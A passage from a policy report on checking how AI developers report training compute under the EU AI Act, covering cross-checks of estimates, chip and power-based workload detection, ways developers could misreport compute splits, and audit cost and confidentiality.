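The study gives two ways to average the estimates into one total. Its main text uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates' product. Its annex, which is draft guidance for developers, uses the harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum.

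The choice of mean can matter near a threshold. If the estimates are 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold, while the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just below it. The harmonic mean is never higher than the geometric mean, so using it favours the developer.

A developer could underreport compute with either average. Erben and colleagues say honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and they would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. A developer that halved one of two matching estimates would lower the geometric mean by 29%, and the gap would still be within the range for honest estimates. A regulator could make a third estimate from the energy used in training, which developers already have to document under the AI Act.

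Even if the two estimates of total compute agreed perfectly, that wouldn't confirm the split. In the false report above, the developer moved 2.88 × 10^22 FLOP from feedback to learning, which changed neither estimate. The two methods also normally disagree by an amount that is large compared with a single category. If the chip-based estimate for the example run were 1.4 times the parameter-based one, the gap would be 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 84% of the feedback compute.

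Comparing the two estimates within each category would be more useful, but it requires separate chip records for rollout, learning and feedback. The factor of 1.4 comes from totals, so it may not apply to each category.

### What outsiders can see

A cloud provider's billing records show how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks is probably training a large model. The records give an upper limit on total compute, but they don't show how it was split between rollout, learning and feedback if those jobs shared chips.

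Getting access to cloud providers' data is also a problem. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and that the AI Act doesn't clearly give regulators a right to this data. Some AI developers also own their data centres, so the provider may not be independent. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud providers for records as proof of compliance.

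Several recent experiments have tested whether physical measurements can identify a chip's work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of an Nvidia H200 chip running 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their method distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models. Training was especially easy to recognise while the software was updating the model's parameters, which is part of learning.

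The chip's own sensors can also help check a declared split. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine types of Nvidia chip. They distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguises that the classifier had not been trained on. The method also assumes that the chip's owner can't falsify the readings, and preventing that would require secure hardware.

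Even an accurate classifier can produce large errors at scale. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook about 3% of other work for training. If a company had 10,000 chips serving customers and 1,000 training models, a classifier with the same error rate would wrongly add the equivalent of 300 chips to the training total.

A monitoring system can also learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this by measuring the electric current flowing into one H200. The system flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used a single model with 168 million parameters, about 300 times smaller than the example run's policy. The system also had to learn from recordings of the declared work alone.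 When those recordings contained training, hidden training could go on without raising any alarm, so an inspector would have to supervise the recording.

Measuring a whole data centre's power use is less intrusive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm that repeated training steps create in that power use. In simulations, they detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator hadn't tried to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The rhythm may be less regular in reinforcement learning because the trainer often has to wait for attempts.

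Network traffic is another possible signal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests identifying workloads from measurements at network switches as well as on chips. It also proposes meters that count a chip's activity, which could help check a total. The accuracy figures above come from power measurements and chip sensors, so they don't show how well network traffic would work on its own.

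### Telling rollouts from customer service

None of those accuracy figures measures how well a method separates rollouts from ordinary use by customers. Separating the two is probably much harder than detecting training, because answering a practice problem takes the same kind of forward passes as answering a customer. Most judging consists of forward passes too. Even a perfect detector of training might therefore find only the 42% of the example run's compute that went to learning.

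Kimpson's results suggest that a partial separation is possible. The current looked different when the model was reading prompts than when it was writing answers. After Kimpson removed prompt reading from the examples of declared work, the system flagged all prompt reading as unfamiliar. The example run's judge reads eight tokens for every one it writes, so its current might differ from the policy's. But summarizing a long document for a customer involves a similar mix of reading and writing.

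Kimpson's system checks whether the chip is doing some kind of declared work, but doesn't identify which kind. If a developer declared both rollouts and customer service, either could run without triggering an alarm.

Parameter transfers might be a better clue. During reinforcement learning, the generator chips need a new copy of the policy after every update or every few updates. Each copy of the example run's policy would be at least 100 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Chips serving customers need new parameters far less often. A cloud provider might be able to see this difference in its network traffic, but someone would have to test whether it could do so reliably.

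The distinction may become harder to make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classifying workloads depends on training and inference having different computational signatures, and that the two may converge.

### Signs of misreporting

A developer can misreport a split without doing any training in secret. The table lists the main ways this can happen and the records most likely to reveal them.

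| Misreporting | Effect on the declared figures | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling judge work as learning | Feedback falls and learning rises | FLOP per parameter per token |
| Labelling rollouts as customer service | Rollout and the total fall | Customer accounts and transfers of new parameters |
| Leaving out discarded attempts | Rollout falls, and sometimes feedback | Logs of attempts started, and generator chip-hours |
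| Buying scores and leaving them out | Feedback and the total fall | Bills, and the source of each score |
| Moving generation or judging to another company | Rollout or feedback falls, along with the total | Contracts, data transfers and missing token counts |
| Understating the judge's size | Feedback falls | Model files and sample reruns |

Purchased scores are easier to trace than to convert into FLOP. If an outside service scored the attempts in the example run, its bill should cover about 128 billion tokens read and 16 billion written. The auditor can check these token counts against the attempts even if the service doesn't disclose its model's size. The bill may not show what each request was for, so the developer should also keep a log that links requests to attempts.

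Moving work to another company can be harder to detect, especially if the developer receives finished attempts that are already scored. Casper and colleagues would count purchased work and treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. The auditor would therefore need the contracts and both companies' records. Erben and colleagues warn that a developer could also divide training among several cloud providers, leaving each with only part of the evidence.

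Some misreporting may be visible only to employees. An engineer might know that the software records a judge's requests under the wrong project, even though every total adds up. EU whistleblower protections cover people who report violations of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider whether they need to add more protections.

### Cost and confidentiality

A basic audit shouldn't require much storage. If the software recorded 100 bytes about each attempt, including its token counts, the source of its score and the updates that used it, the log for the example run's 16 million attempts would be 1.6 gigabytes. Saving every attempt in full would take hundreds of gigabytes, but storing them would still cost little compared with the run. Staff time would probably cost more than storage, particularly if the developer had to reconstruct records after training or repeat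 old steps on new software.

Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to track its compute carefully already, because compute is expensive. But they expect formal reporting to require more rigorous records than companies keep for themselves. A regulator could limit the extra work by asking every developer for basic counts and requesting reruns only when the counts conflict or a category is close to a limit.

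Confidentiality is a stronger objection. A developer may not want to reveal the size of its policy or judge, how many attempts it discards, or how much it relies on another company's model. Reporting only totals doesn't fully protect these secrets. Anyone who knows the example run's rollout compute and how many tokens it generated can divide the compute by twice the number of tokens to get the policy's size, 50 billion active parameters.

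A developer could give the detailed records only to the regulator or an independent auditor, and publish rounded shares of compute for rollout, learning and feedback. In the EU, the Commission can already request documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. The developer would still have to trust whoever receives the records, and a leak could help its competitors.

Technical methods could reduce the trust required. Rahman and Tajdari's sensor readings don't include a model's parameters or training data, but they don't reveal the split either. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests confidential computing, which processes data inside a protected part of a chip. A developer could use it to prove facts about its work without handing over the code or data. In principle, those facts could include the number of tokens generated, judged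 and trained on. The proof would have to cover every chip used in the run, including those at outside judge services, or the developer could still leave out some of the feedback.
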